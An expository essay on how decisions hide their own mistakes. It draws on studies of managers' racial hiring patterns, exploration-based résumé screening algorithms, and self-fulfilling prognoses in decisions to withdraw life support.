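Volunteers in laboratory games lost a few points or euros when they made mistakes. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same pattern in the personnel records of one of the largest employers in the United States. The records run from February 2009 to October 2016 and cover about a million permanent workers, more than 27,000 managers and more than 4,000 stores. The main analysis follows 7,615 managers who started hiring at the company in that period and the 138,323 Black and white workers they hired. Half of these managers made seven or fewer such hires, so one early disappointing hire could be a large part of their experience.

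Each department manager chose staff from a shortlist drawn up by the personnel office. Applicants did not apply to a particular manager, and managers in the same store chose from a common pool.

The records do not show what managers thought of their workers, so Benson and Lepage used length of employment instead, since replacing staff is expensive and workers who stayed longer tended to sell more. They counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or lost the job within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed in the position for at least a year. Outcomes were similar for Black and white hires. About 21% of Black hires and 19% of white hires were bad experiences, while 9% and 11%, respectively, were good ones.

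Two new managers in the same store might each hire a Black cashier, one of whom quits after a month while the other stays. If chance decided which manager got which cashier, a later difference in whom the managers hire probably results from their different experiences. Benson and Lepage compared managers this way across all the stores, adjusting for the date, local unemployment, the number of workers hired and other factors. They assumed that, after these adjustments, chance determines how long a manager's first hires stay.

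When a manager's first Black hires left within three months, the Black share of the manager's hires fell by about 14% over the next three rounds of hiring and by about 5% over the three after that. A round was any month in which the manager hired someone, and six rounds took 12 to 15 months on average. In the first round after the bad experience, about 33% of these managers hired at least one Black worker, compared with about 48% of other managers. Twelve rounds later, after about two and a half years, they were still 5 percentage points less likely than other managers to have hired any Black worker since.

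A good first experience had no reliable effect on later Black hiring. But when Benson and Lepage looked at each manager's most recent hires instead of the first ones, the Black share of hires rose by about 2 percentage points in the next round after a good experience with Black workers, and fell by about 3.5 points after a bad one. The increase had nearly disappeared by the following round, while the decrease took about three rounds, or seven and a half months, to fade. The hot stove effect predicts this pattern, although the comparison is imperfect because managers may learn more from a quick departure than from a long stay.

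Benson and Lepage estimate that without the effect of first experiences, Black workers would have made up 25% of new hires instead of 23.3%, or about 1,000 more people a year. This estimate is less certain than the fall in Black hiring after a bad first experience. When they repeatedly resampled the data, nearly a tenth of the results had the opposite sign.

Managers who had had a bad experience also seemed to demand more of the next Black applicant. The Black workers they hired later were less likely to leave within three months. Benson and Lepage explain this with a model in which a manager predicts an applicant's performance from two things:

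**Expected performance = (1 − λ) × opinion of the group + λ × impression of the applicant**

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a manager sets it at 0.5 and hires anyone whose expected performance is at least 0.7. If her opinion of the group is 0.8, an applicant needs to make an impression of at least 0.6. If a bad hire lowers that opinion to 0.6, the next applicant from the group needs at least 0.8. The manager will now turn away some applicants from the group whom she would have hired before.

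### Prejudice, store differences and memory

Prejudice is the most obvious rival explanation. In *Discrimination in Hiring*, Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn studied 48,755 new salespeople at a major US retailer and found that, within the same store, managers were significantly more likely to hire workers of their own race. A fixed racial preference could also produce the pattern in Benson and Lepage's records if prejudiced managers treated Black workers badly, drove them out and then hired fewer of them.

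Fixed prejudice is a poor explanation for the drop in Black hiring after a bad experience, although it may still affect hiring at the company. Prejudiced managers should take longer to hire their first Black worker, but managers who took longer than expected were no more likely to have a bad first experience. Prejudiced managers should also keep driving Black workers out, but a bad experience made another one less likely. And Black hiring fell even when workers had left for reasons largely outside the manager's control, such as pay or benefits, though by less. The study cannot measure how managers who never hired a Black worker would have reacted if they had.

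Comparing managers within the same store rules out lasting differences in customers, local population and applicants. How well Black workers had done in a department before a new manager arrived did not predict whom that manager hired first, which is evidence against the explanation that some departments are harder places for Black workers to succeed. When managers moved to another store, their earlier bad experiences still seemed to affect their hiring, but that estimate is based on only 977 rounds of hiring and is too imprecise to count for much.

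Stronger memory for bad events is harder to rule out as an explanation at the retailer than in the bean game, because no manager could see how rejected applicants would have performed. Benson and Lepage do not establish why managers reacted more strongly to bad experiences with Black workers than with white ones. Managers may have known less about Black workers to begin with, or a stereotype may have made the disappointments easier to remember. A bad experience may also have changed a manager's feelings about Black workers rather than her estimate of how well they perform.

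Their model shows that a smaller group can be at a disadvantage even without any of these. If fewer applicants come from a group, a manager hires from it less often, so a mistaken opinion of the group takes longer to correct. Consistent with this, a bad first experience cut Black hiring by 46% over the next three rounds in areas with relatively small Black populations, compared with 13% elsewhere. But both estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference in the overall pattern is only borderline significant.

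### Whether pooling experience would help

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) gives a fuller theory of how hiring can preserve a mistake. In its model, employers are unsure how productive one of two groups of workers is, and they learn by hiring. Employers who overestimate the group find out by hiring from it, but those who underestimate it may stop hiring from it and stay wrong. Apparent prejudice can therefore be a mistaken estimate that the employer has stopped testing. Lepage also tested the model in an experimental labor market, and the results supported its key predictions.

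The theory also predicts that employers who hire more people learn faster. They collect more evidence and have more future decisions to use it in, so testing a doubtful opinion is worth more to them. This applies to large workplaces that make hiring decisions centrally. Even a very large company can learn slowly if each of its managers hires alone.

The retailer was such a company. Benson and Lepage found that its managers responded to their experiences with their own hires but not to the experiences of other managers in the same store.

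Benson and Lepage calculate that a single manager has a 20% to 25% chance of seeing all of their first Black hires leave within three months. If the four or five managers in a typical store pooled their first experiences, the chance that every one of those hires left would fall below 1%. About a fifth of the hires would still leave early, but managers would see those departures alongside the workers who stayed. Having colleagues nearby was evidently not enough, so someone would have to collect the results and make sure managers used them. Benson and Lepage suggest centralized hiring or algorithms that draw on many managers' experience, as well as moving managers between stores.

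Pooling managers' records makes any one manager's bad luck matter less, but the combined record still covers only the people they hired. Pooling works best when managers' opinions of a group differ, because those with higher opinions keep hiring its members and adding to the evidence. If every manager followed the same low estimate, the evidence would stop coming in.

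## A résumé screening algorithm with and without exploration

When a company screens all its applicants with one algorithm, how long a mistakenly low estimate lasts depends largely on how the algorithm chooses. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared an algorithm that always picks the applicants who look best with one that also favors applicants about whom it has little data. The paper first appeared as a working paper in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026.

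The data came from a Fortune 500 company in the United States and covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs such as data scientist and financial analyst. Each opening drew about 200 applications. Recruiters screened applicants only on what they had submitted online and rejected 95% of them. About one interview in ten led to a hire. Interviews take skilled employees away from other work, so the firm had good reason to want fewer interviews that didn't lead to a hire.

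### Two ways to rank applicants

Both algorithms start with the same estimate of each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. Li and colleagues produced it by fitting a standard statistical model to data on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the firm had interviewed. The model uses 106 features of each applicant, including education, work history, race and gender. Its predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one interviewee who got the job and one who did not, it ranked the successful one higher 64% of the time.

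The supervised model learns in the standard way, from past examples with known results, and picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the results of its choices to the data and refitted the model. It is still a greedy rule after refitting, so the new data mainly describe the kinds of people it already favors.

Li and colleagues believe that most commercial hiring algorithms use supervised learning. One common variant counts everyone the firm never interviewed as a failure. An applicant rejected by mistake then enters the data as evidence that the rejection was right, which is worse than leaving no evidence.

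The other algorithm is an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. Its bonus for uncertainty is larger for applicants who differ more from the people in the data:

**Score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B**

**B = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]**

Here x is the list of an applicant's features and x̄ is the list of their average values across everyone in the data, so x − x̄ measures how unusual the applicant is. V is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, V⁻¹, gives an unusual feature more weight when the data contain few examples of it. The number 1.96, which sets the weight on exploration, comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the data.

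With a single yes-or-no feature, the formula becomes much simpler:

**B = √(1/m − 1/n)**

In this version, n is the number of past interviewees and m is the number who share the applicant's answer. Suppose the firm has interviewed 2,500 people, and 25 of them had a theater degree. Five of those 25 (20%) got the job, compared with 30% of everyone else. Frank, who has no theater degree, and Gina, who has one, apply for the last interview slot.

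| | Frank | Gina |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviewees with the same answer | 2,475 | 25 |
| Predicted chance of a hire | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bonus (1.96 × B) | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| UCB score | 0.304 | 0.59 |

The supervised model picks Frank and the UCB model picks Gina. Gina's 59% score includes the bonus, so it is not her chance of getting the job. In this simple case the bonus is larger than ordinary statistics would justify, since a standard 95% interval for five hires in 25 interviews only reaches about 36%. Gina would still outscore Frank with that smaller bonus.

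Each interview with a theater graduate increases m and shrinks the bonus. If 20% is their true rate and applicants of both kinds keep coming, the UCB model interviews about 250 more theater graduates before it turns back to people like Frank. The firm gets 50 hires from those interviews instead of 75, so it gives up 25 hires to learn this rate.

But suppose the first 25 were unlucky and the true rate is 40%. Then the same 250 interviews produce 100 hires, and the estimate for theater graduates rises to 38%. From then on, the model picks them even without a bonus. The supervised model's estimate stays at 20%, based on only 25 interviews, as long as there are enough people like Frank to fill the interview slots.

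The study's scores are harder to read as probabilities than Gina's. Few interviewees got the job, so a model could look accurate by predicting that nobody would. To prevent this, Li and colleagues trained both models on samples in which half the people had got the job, according to the appendix to the 2024 draft. As a result, the scores overstate applicants' chances of getting the job, though they still rank applicants.

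### Whom each model would interview

Li and colleagues then ran both models on the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model had to choose 2,275 people, the same number the recruiters had interviewed. The hiring yield in the last row is the share of interviews that lead to a hire, and it is an estimate for the two models.

| | All applicants | Recruiters | Supervised model | UCB model |
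|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hiring yield | unknown | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The recruiters interviewed about 214 Black or Hispanic applicants. The supervised model would have selected about 96 for interviews, and the UCB model about 553.

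The UCB model gives a bonus for any rare feature and has no explicit goal of increasing diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly for race itself and partly for other features more common among them. Their share of interviews could exceed their share of applications because the bonus depends on rarity and no target share limits it.

When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the UCB model's interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than among the recruiters' choices. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants had been receiving smaller exploration bonuses because so many applicants were Asian. Without that information, the model gave them larger bonuses for their less common degrees and jobs. The estimated yield fell only slightly.

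The supervised model's low scores for Black and Hispanic applicants had some basis in the records. These applicants received 9.4% of the later interviews but made up less than 5% of all hires over the whole period, which suggests that their interviews led to hires only about half as often as average. But those results cover only the people recruiters chose to interview. Li and colleagues conclude that recruiters passed over stronger Black and Hispanic candidates in favor of weaker ones from the same groups. If so, the records made these groups look worse than they were, and a model trained on them would repeat the recruiters' avoidance errors.

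### What the hiring yield leaves out

The supervised model is the best of the three by the firm's own measure. A manager who compared yields of 10%, 27% and 32% would choose it, and every later report of a 32% yield would seem to confirm the choice.

The yield does not reflect how many good applicants the model rejected. Suppose the model picks 100 applicants and the firm hires 32 of them. The yield is 32% whether the firm would have hired ten of the rejected applicants after an interview or 300. Computer scientists call this kind of measure precision, the share of selected cases that turn out to be good. Recall, the share of all good cases that the model selected, would account for the wrongly rejected applicants, but calculating it requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

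Success measures of this kind are common wherever institutions choose among applicants. A bank's repayment rate covers only the people it lent to, and a university's graduation rate covers only the students it admitted. Either rate can rise because the institution has become better at choosing, or because it has become more cautious and turns away many people who would have done well. Since pursuit errors lower the rate but avoidance errors don't appear in it, anyone paid to raise the rate has a reason to reject doubtful cases.

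The firm's records give some indication of whom the supervised model would have missed, because recruiters had interviewed some of the people it ranked low. Li and colleagues had each model rank the 2,275 interviewees and compared the top quarters. Of the people only the UCB model put in its top quarter, 14% got the job, compared with 10% of those only the supervised model put there. The difference is too small to establish that the UCB model ranked people better. But 14% is above the 10% average for all interviewees, and selecting by the supervised model's ranking would have replaced these people with others who were hired at no higher a rate.

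### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The yields of 32% and 27% cover many applicants whom the recruiters had rejected, so nobody knows how their interviews would have gone. Li and colleagues estimated those outcomes by giving more weight to similar applicants who were interviewed. Suppose a model picks 100 applicants with a certain background, of whom the recruiters interviewed ten and the firm hired three. Each of the ten then counts as ten applicants, so the estimate is that 30 of the 100 would have been hired.

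The method fails if the recruiters chose those ten for some good quality that the data do not record. The other 90 would then be worse, and the estimate would be too high. In this case the recruiters had little unrecorded information to base their choices on, because they saw the same standardized information as the researchers, apart from details such as the exact university.

The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a further check. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants passed by strict recruiters should have done better in their interviews than those passed by lenient ones, but they did not.

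This makes the weighted estimates more credible but does not confirm their size. Even among actual interviewees whom both models ranked in their top quarter, only 23% got the job. The higher figures depend on a small number of people, each representing many others. The evidence that both models would beat the recruiters is stronger than the evidence that they would roughly triple the yield, because the recruiters' preferences were, if anything, slightly negatively related to who got the job.

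Random assignment also identifies the borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their application. Of the borderline applicants in the top half of the UCB scores, 8.5% got the job, compared with 6.3% of those in the bottom half. For the supervised scores, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. The margins of error are too wide to be confident of either difference. The models differed much more clearly in which borderline applicants they rated highly. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4% of those the supervised model rated highly and 14% of those it rated poorly, compared with 10% and 7% for the UCB model.

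All of these checks depend on the recruiters being inconsistent. Weighting works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of an interview, and the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters requires both kinds. If the firm had let the supervised model decide, everyone below the cut-off would have had no chance of an interview, and nobody could have repeated the analysis on the new data. The model would have selected applicants better than the recruiters did, but the firm could not have found the model's mistakes unless it kept interviewing some rejected applicants at random.

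### Whether exploration repays its cost

Taken at face value, the results show that exploration made hiring less efficient. The UCB model's yield was five percentage points lower than the supervised model's, which means about 114 fewer hires over 2,275 interviews. To hire 320 people, a firm would need 1,000 interviews with the supervised model and about 1,185 with the UCB model. A company with urgent vacancies could reasonably prefer the supervised model, just as an impatient learner can be right to abandon an option early.

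The five-point difference is less certain. When Li and colleagues followed the estimated yields over time, they found no statistically significant difference between the two models. The UCB model did slightly better on the actual interviewees the models disagreed about, and the two did equally well on borderline applicants. Still, the theory predicts some loss at first, since the UCB model is designed to pass over some people with better predictions.

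Later learning could make up for the lost hires, but the data do not show that it did. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. The supervised model's yield seemed to decline while the UCB model's stayed steadier, and by the end the two were about equal. This is weak evidence of a later benefit, because the estimates are noisy and an equal yield would only prevent further losses. To recover 114 hires, the UCB model's yield would need to be five percentage points higher over another 2,275 interviews.

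The UCB model also kept choosing Black and Hispanic applicants at about the same rate throughout. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these applicants' results were good enough not to lower the model's estimates. It could also mean that the model had too little new data to change its estimates.

Both models got little new data because they could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If the UCB model chose 50 theater graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it got five results instead of the 50 it would have got in live use. The recruiters' earlier avoidance limited what the models could explore, so the study probably understates how fast a UCB model can learn.

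To see what faster learning might look like, Li and colleagues ran simulations with an invented interview result for every applicant. In one, Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily through 2018 until every one of them would have got the job. The UCB model picked more Black applicants, at first because of the bonus and then because their results had raised its estimates. The supervised model adjusted much more slowly, but it still chose a few Black applicants, and their results were enough to correct it eventually.

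When the simulated improvement was among white or Asian applicants, the supervised model's estimates rose quickly because it was already selecting many of them. The UCB model's estimates also rose quickly, but its bonus for rarer applicants delayed it in selecting more white or Asian applicants. When the simulated change was instead a decline in quality among Black or Hispanic applicants, the UCB model selected fewer of them but kept selecting a few to keep learning about them. So exploration helped most with groups that the supervised model rarely selected, and it could slow the response to improvement in other groups.

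These simulated changes were far larger than any a real firm is likely to see. They show how the UCB model would recover from an outdated estimate, but not whether this would happen often enough in a real firm to justify the exploration. Li and colleagues expect the supervised model to do as well or better where data are plentiful and applicants do not change much, and exploration to be more useful where data are sparse or the link between a résumé and success is shifting.

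A quota also brings in people whom the supervised model would reject. Li and colleagues tried one that matched the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees to their share of applicants, and the estimated yield fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to the quota's rigidity, because it required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee from every batch of 100 applications, whether or not the batch contained a strong candidate. The UCB model could select several from one batch and none from the next.

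The explanation is plausible, but a quota alone could hardly have lowered the yield so much. Judging by the racial makeup of the two groups, the quota needed to replace only about 17% of the supervised model's choices. Even if everyone it removed would have got the job and nobody it added would have, the yield would have dropped from 32% to about 15%. Either something else differed between the two versions or the estimate is badly off, so the comparison is weak evidence about quotas in general.

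### Getting the job and doing it well

Li and colleagues used only past records. They write that an ideal test would randomly assign applicants to be screened by recruiters, a supervised model or an exploring model. This would supply the missing interview results and show how recruiters and interviewers react to unfamiliar candidates recommended by a program.

A hire is also an incomplete measure of a good choice because it depends on the applicant accepting the offer. A model trained to predict hires might therefore learn to favor people with few alternatives. To check this, the researchers retrained both models to predict offers instead. The supervised model then gave less than 2% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the UCB model gave them about 15%. Both models again had higher estimated yields than the recruiters.

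There is much less evidence about job performance. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. Among later hires with ratings, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to earn a top rating, and neither model's hiring score had a clear link to ratings. Among those with promotion records, people with high scores from the UCB model were more likely to be promoted. These samples contain only about 200 people each, all of whom had already passed the firm's interviews. There is no sign in them that recruiters were giving up easy hires to find better workers, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

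Exploration can correct a mistaken estimate only if the results it collects are fair. The interviewers at this firm were its own employees, and they may have shared prejudices with the recruiters. If they marked down theater graduates regardless of their answers, another 250 interviews would produce only unfair results. The UCB model would lower its estimate of theater graduates and stop choosing them, and this mistake would be based on far more data than before.

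## Medical prognosis and the withdrawal of treatment

When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die, the patient usually dies, and the hospital records a death. The record seems to confirm their prognosis, even if the patient could have recovered. In hiring, by contrast, an employer who rejects an applicant gets no result to record.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes*, give the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after his heart stopped and his brain went without oxygen. Tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect that if he ever wakes, his quality of life will be extremely poor. They and his family decide to withdraw life support. He then dies, so if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

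A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps cause the predicted outcome. In Hans's case the avoidance is total and irreversible, and the result looks like evidence that the avoidance was right.

### A hundred patients

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, but 20 of them would survive with continued care. The table shows how accurate the prediction looks if doctors withdraw treatment from none of them, from 90 typical patients, or from all 100.

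| | Care continues for all 100 | Doctors withdraw it from 90 | Doctors withdraw it from all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| Survivors | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Apparent accuracy | 80% | 98% | 100% |

The more often doctors act on the prediction, the more accurate it looks. In the middle column, two of the ten patients who stayed on life support survived, which could reveal the mistake. But with only ten patients, there was an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all of them would die.

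Suppose doctors withdraw care from 100 patients who are predicted to die, 20 of whom would have survived with treatment. The prediction changes the outcome for those 20, but for the other 80 it changes only how or when they die. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls the first kind of case "transformative" and the second "operative", and argues that both prevent doctors from learning. All 100 deaths look the same in the record, so nobody can tell which 20 were avoidable.

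A bleak prediction can also affect care without a formal decision to withdraw it. According to *Burying our mistakes* (2020), patients with a poor prognosis may not get the ventilation, monitoring or brain surgery that others receive, and as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, 123 of 170 hospital deaths at two Dutch trauma centers followed the withdrawal of treatment.

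### How a harmful model can keep its measured accuracy

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a common measure of a model's accuracy can stay the same or improve while the model harms patients. A hospital may therefore fail to catch a harmful model by checking its accuracy after doctors start using it.

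That measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts survival, it is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The proof covers a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups that differ in one feature, such as how fast a tumor grows. Doctors used to treat everyone, but now they treat only the group with the better predicted survival. The mix of patients stays the same, and in each group some patients live and some die. Two conditions are then enough for a harmful model to keep its AUC:

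- The treatment would have improved survival in the group that no longer gets it, so using the model harms that group.
- The treatment does not reduce survival in either group, so the AUC cannot fall.

Survival stays the same among patients whom doctors still treat and falls among those they stop treating. The wider gap makes it easier for the model to separate survivors from those who die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Fast-growing tumors kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. A hospital that reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival will therefore withhold it from those it would help most. With invented numbers for 100 patients in each group, the results might look like this:

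| | Slow-growing tumors: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumors: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumors get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. The proof holds however accurate the model was on past data, so a high score before use does not rule out harm.

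A model's AUC can also rise when patients benefit. If doctors had previously treated nobody and now gave a helpful treatment to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC would rise because more of that group survived. But if a model leads doctors to give a helpful drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, its AUC may fall because the drug prevents heart attacks that the model predicted. A hospital that discarded every model whose AUC fell would therefore discard some that help patients.

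Calibration, another common check, compares predicted chances with actual rates. It would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference.

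But the usual remedy for poor calibration is to update the model with recent data. In this example, that would lower the prediction for fast-growing tumors from 40% to 20%. The updated model would be well calibrated, and the same patients would still go without radiotherapy.

The proof does not directly cover intensive care, where doctors were already withdrawing treatment from some patients before they used any model. The problem can also arise without advanced software. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score, a tool from the 1980s meant to spare lung cancer patients with a poor prognosis from overtreatment.

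### How many patients might have recovered

To estimate how many patients would have recovered if doctors had not withdrawn life support, researchers can ask experts to judge each case or look at similar patients whose treatment continued.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) used experts in their study *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, which covered 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest and entered the hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have withheld some treatments.

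Thirty-eight specialists, working in groups of three or four, reviewed these 1,431 deaths. They saw the brain scans and recordings of brain activity and could ask for more details from the medical record. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if life support had continued. A patient who would have depended on others for daily care still counted as recovering.

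| Estimated chance of recovery | Deaths where at least one expert gave this estimate | Deaths where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| At least 5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| At least 10% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8% figure is the share of patients for whom at least one expert estimated at least a 1% chance of recovery, not the share who would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%. The results suggest that most of these patients would have died anyway, but that doctors could not always tell which ones.

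No one can check the low estimates. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and hid the outcomes. The experts rated these patients' chances highly, which shows that they could recognize a good prognosis, but not that an estimate of 3% was accurate. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, and they had built their expertise without seeing what happens when treatment continues. Their estimates may therefore be too low.

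The timing of the deaths is another reason for doubt. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but about a quarter of the patients who recovered did not wake until after 91 hours.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) used data from TRACK-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury at 18 American trauma centers. They used details such as age and injury severity to calculate each patient's probability of having life support withdrawn. They then matched 80 of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal to patients with a similar probability whose treatment had continued.

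Of the 56 matched patients whom the researchers could follow to six months, 31 (55%) had died. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence. The hospital group's announcement, Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), gives the figure as more than 40%. Either way, roughly one in six of the 56 recovered that far. In the matched group with the highest probability of withdrawal, this level of recovery took until twelve months after the injury.

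Matching has the same weaknesses as the estimates for rejected job applicants. The results are too high if doctors or families continued treatment because of a hopeful sign missing from the data, and the method would fail if every hospital followed the same cut-off. The sample of 56 patients is also too small for a precise estimate.

UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a later analysis, followed patients for two years at one of the TRACK-TBI hospitals. More than a third of those fully dependent three months after injury later regained at least partial independence. Patients who recovered well often did not follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury. The patients came from the same registry, so these findings are not fully independent support for the earlier results.

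### Why withdrawal can still be right

Even an accurate prognosis would not settle whether to continue treatment, because it can mean weeks of invasive care before death, or survival with disabilities that the patient would have found unacceptable. In the example of 100 patients, continuing treatment for everyone would save 20 people and put the other 80 through further intensive care before they died.

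Mertens and colleagues say the decision about Hans may be "highly reasonable", although it makes the prognosis impossible to check. Elmer and colleagues write that families can ethically choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, and that the results of their study do not show whether any particular decision was wrong. Shawn Eagle, who led the study at UPMC, says withdrawal is sometimes the right decision.

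Withdrawing treatment from a patient who might have recovered is not always an avoidance error. A family that knows the patient has a 20% chance of survival, and declines further treatment because the patient would not have wanted it, has not underestimated that chance. But if doctors tell the family there is no chance, and the family would have continued treatment at 20%, the false prognosis causes an avoidance error.

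Some families may also overestimate the risk that the patient will survive but never regain awareness. Mass General Brigham reports that a lasting vegetative state was unlikely at six months among the matched patients whose treatment continued. Severe disability was a more realistic concern, especially for patients with a high probability of having treatment withdrawn.

### The role of machine learning so far

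Machine learning appears to play only a small part in these decisions. Mass General Brigham said in 2024 that no medical guideline or precise algorithm could determine which patients with severe brain injuries were likely to recover. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that some new models seem to outperform older scores but lack systematic evidence that they work. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025) lists prognosis as a promising use of AI and real-time use as an unsolved problem. Published research could miss informal use, such as a doctor asking a chatbot about a patient.

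Doctors can misuse older statistical scores too. The IMPACT model uses early examinations and scans to estimate the risk of death or severe disability after a brain injury. Eagle says that such models are useful for studying populations but were never designed for decisions about individuals. Some patients in the UPMC study with a high predicted risk later became independent.

The self-fulfilling prophecies in today's records therefore come mainly from human judgment. A machine learning model that attributes every death after withdrawal of treatment to the patient's condition alone would learn the doctors' pessimism as well as the effects of the condition. If many hospitals then adopted that model, patients whom some doctors would have continued to treat might have their treatment withdrawn.

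A model can also keep an outdated estimate in use. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure have less than a 10% chance of survival, so doctors stop offering them ECMO. The technology later improves enough to help these patients, but nobody notices because none of them receive it.

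*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. Large datasets might also help researchers find patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis. This could stop a model from learning from its own effects, but it would leave the model with fewer cases.

### Withholding the prediction

Another precaution is to hide predictions that might mislead doctors. This assumes that a doctor who sees no prediction will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). The experiment concerned treatment for acute respiratory failure, not the withdrawal of life support.

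Each clinician read nine descriptions based on real patients and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. For the remaining six, half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". They also replaced a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those few correct ones.

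| | No AI | Clinicians saw the predictions | The AI withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily.

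When the AI withheld predictions, the share of treatments missed rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used similar tools before and by 13 points among those who had not. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. The study also used written cases, which lacked the pressures of a hospital.

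In this experiment, withholding predictions reduced pursuit errors but left more avoidance errors than there were without AI. The results do not show that withholding a prediction would lead doctors to give up on a patient in a coma, but developers should test how doctors respond before treating it as a safe default.

### Finding mistakes without experimenting on patients

Hospitals cannot use random exploration here, because it would mean overriding the decisions of randomly chosen families to see which patients recovered. But they can wait longer before making a prognosis. UCSF's *Long-Term Prognosis for Some Patients With Severe Brain Injury Better Than Expected* (2021) reports that the American Academy of Neurology advised doctors in 2018 to wait at least 28 days after a severe brain injury before telling a family that a patient was beyond hope.

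*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the plan for a trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, requires doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. A doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received then makes the prognosis, without recommending whether to withdraw life support. Until then, doctors may not withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome, though they may do so because of an earlier directive from the patient or irreversible organ failure.

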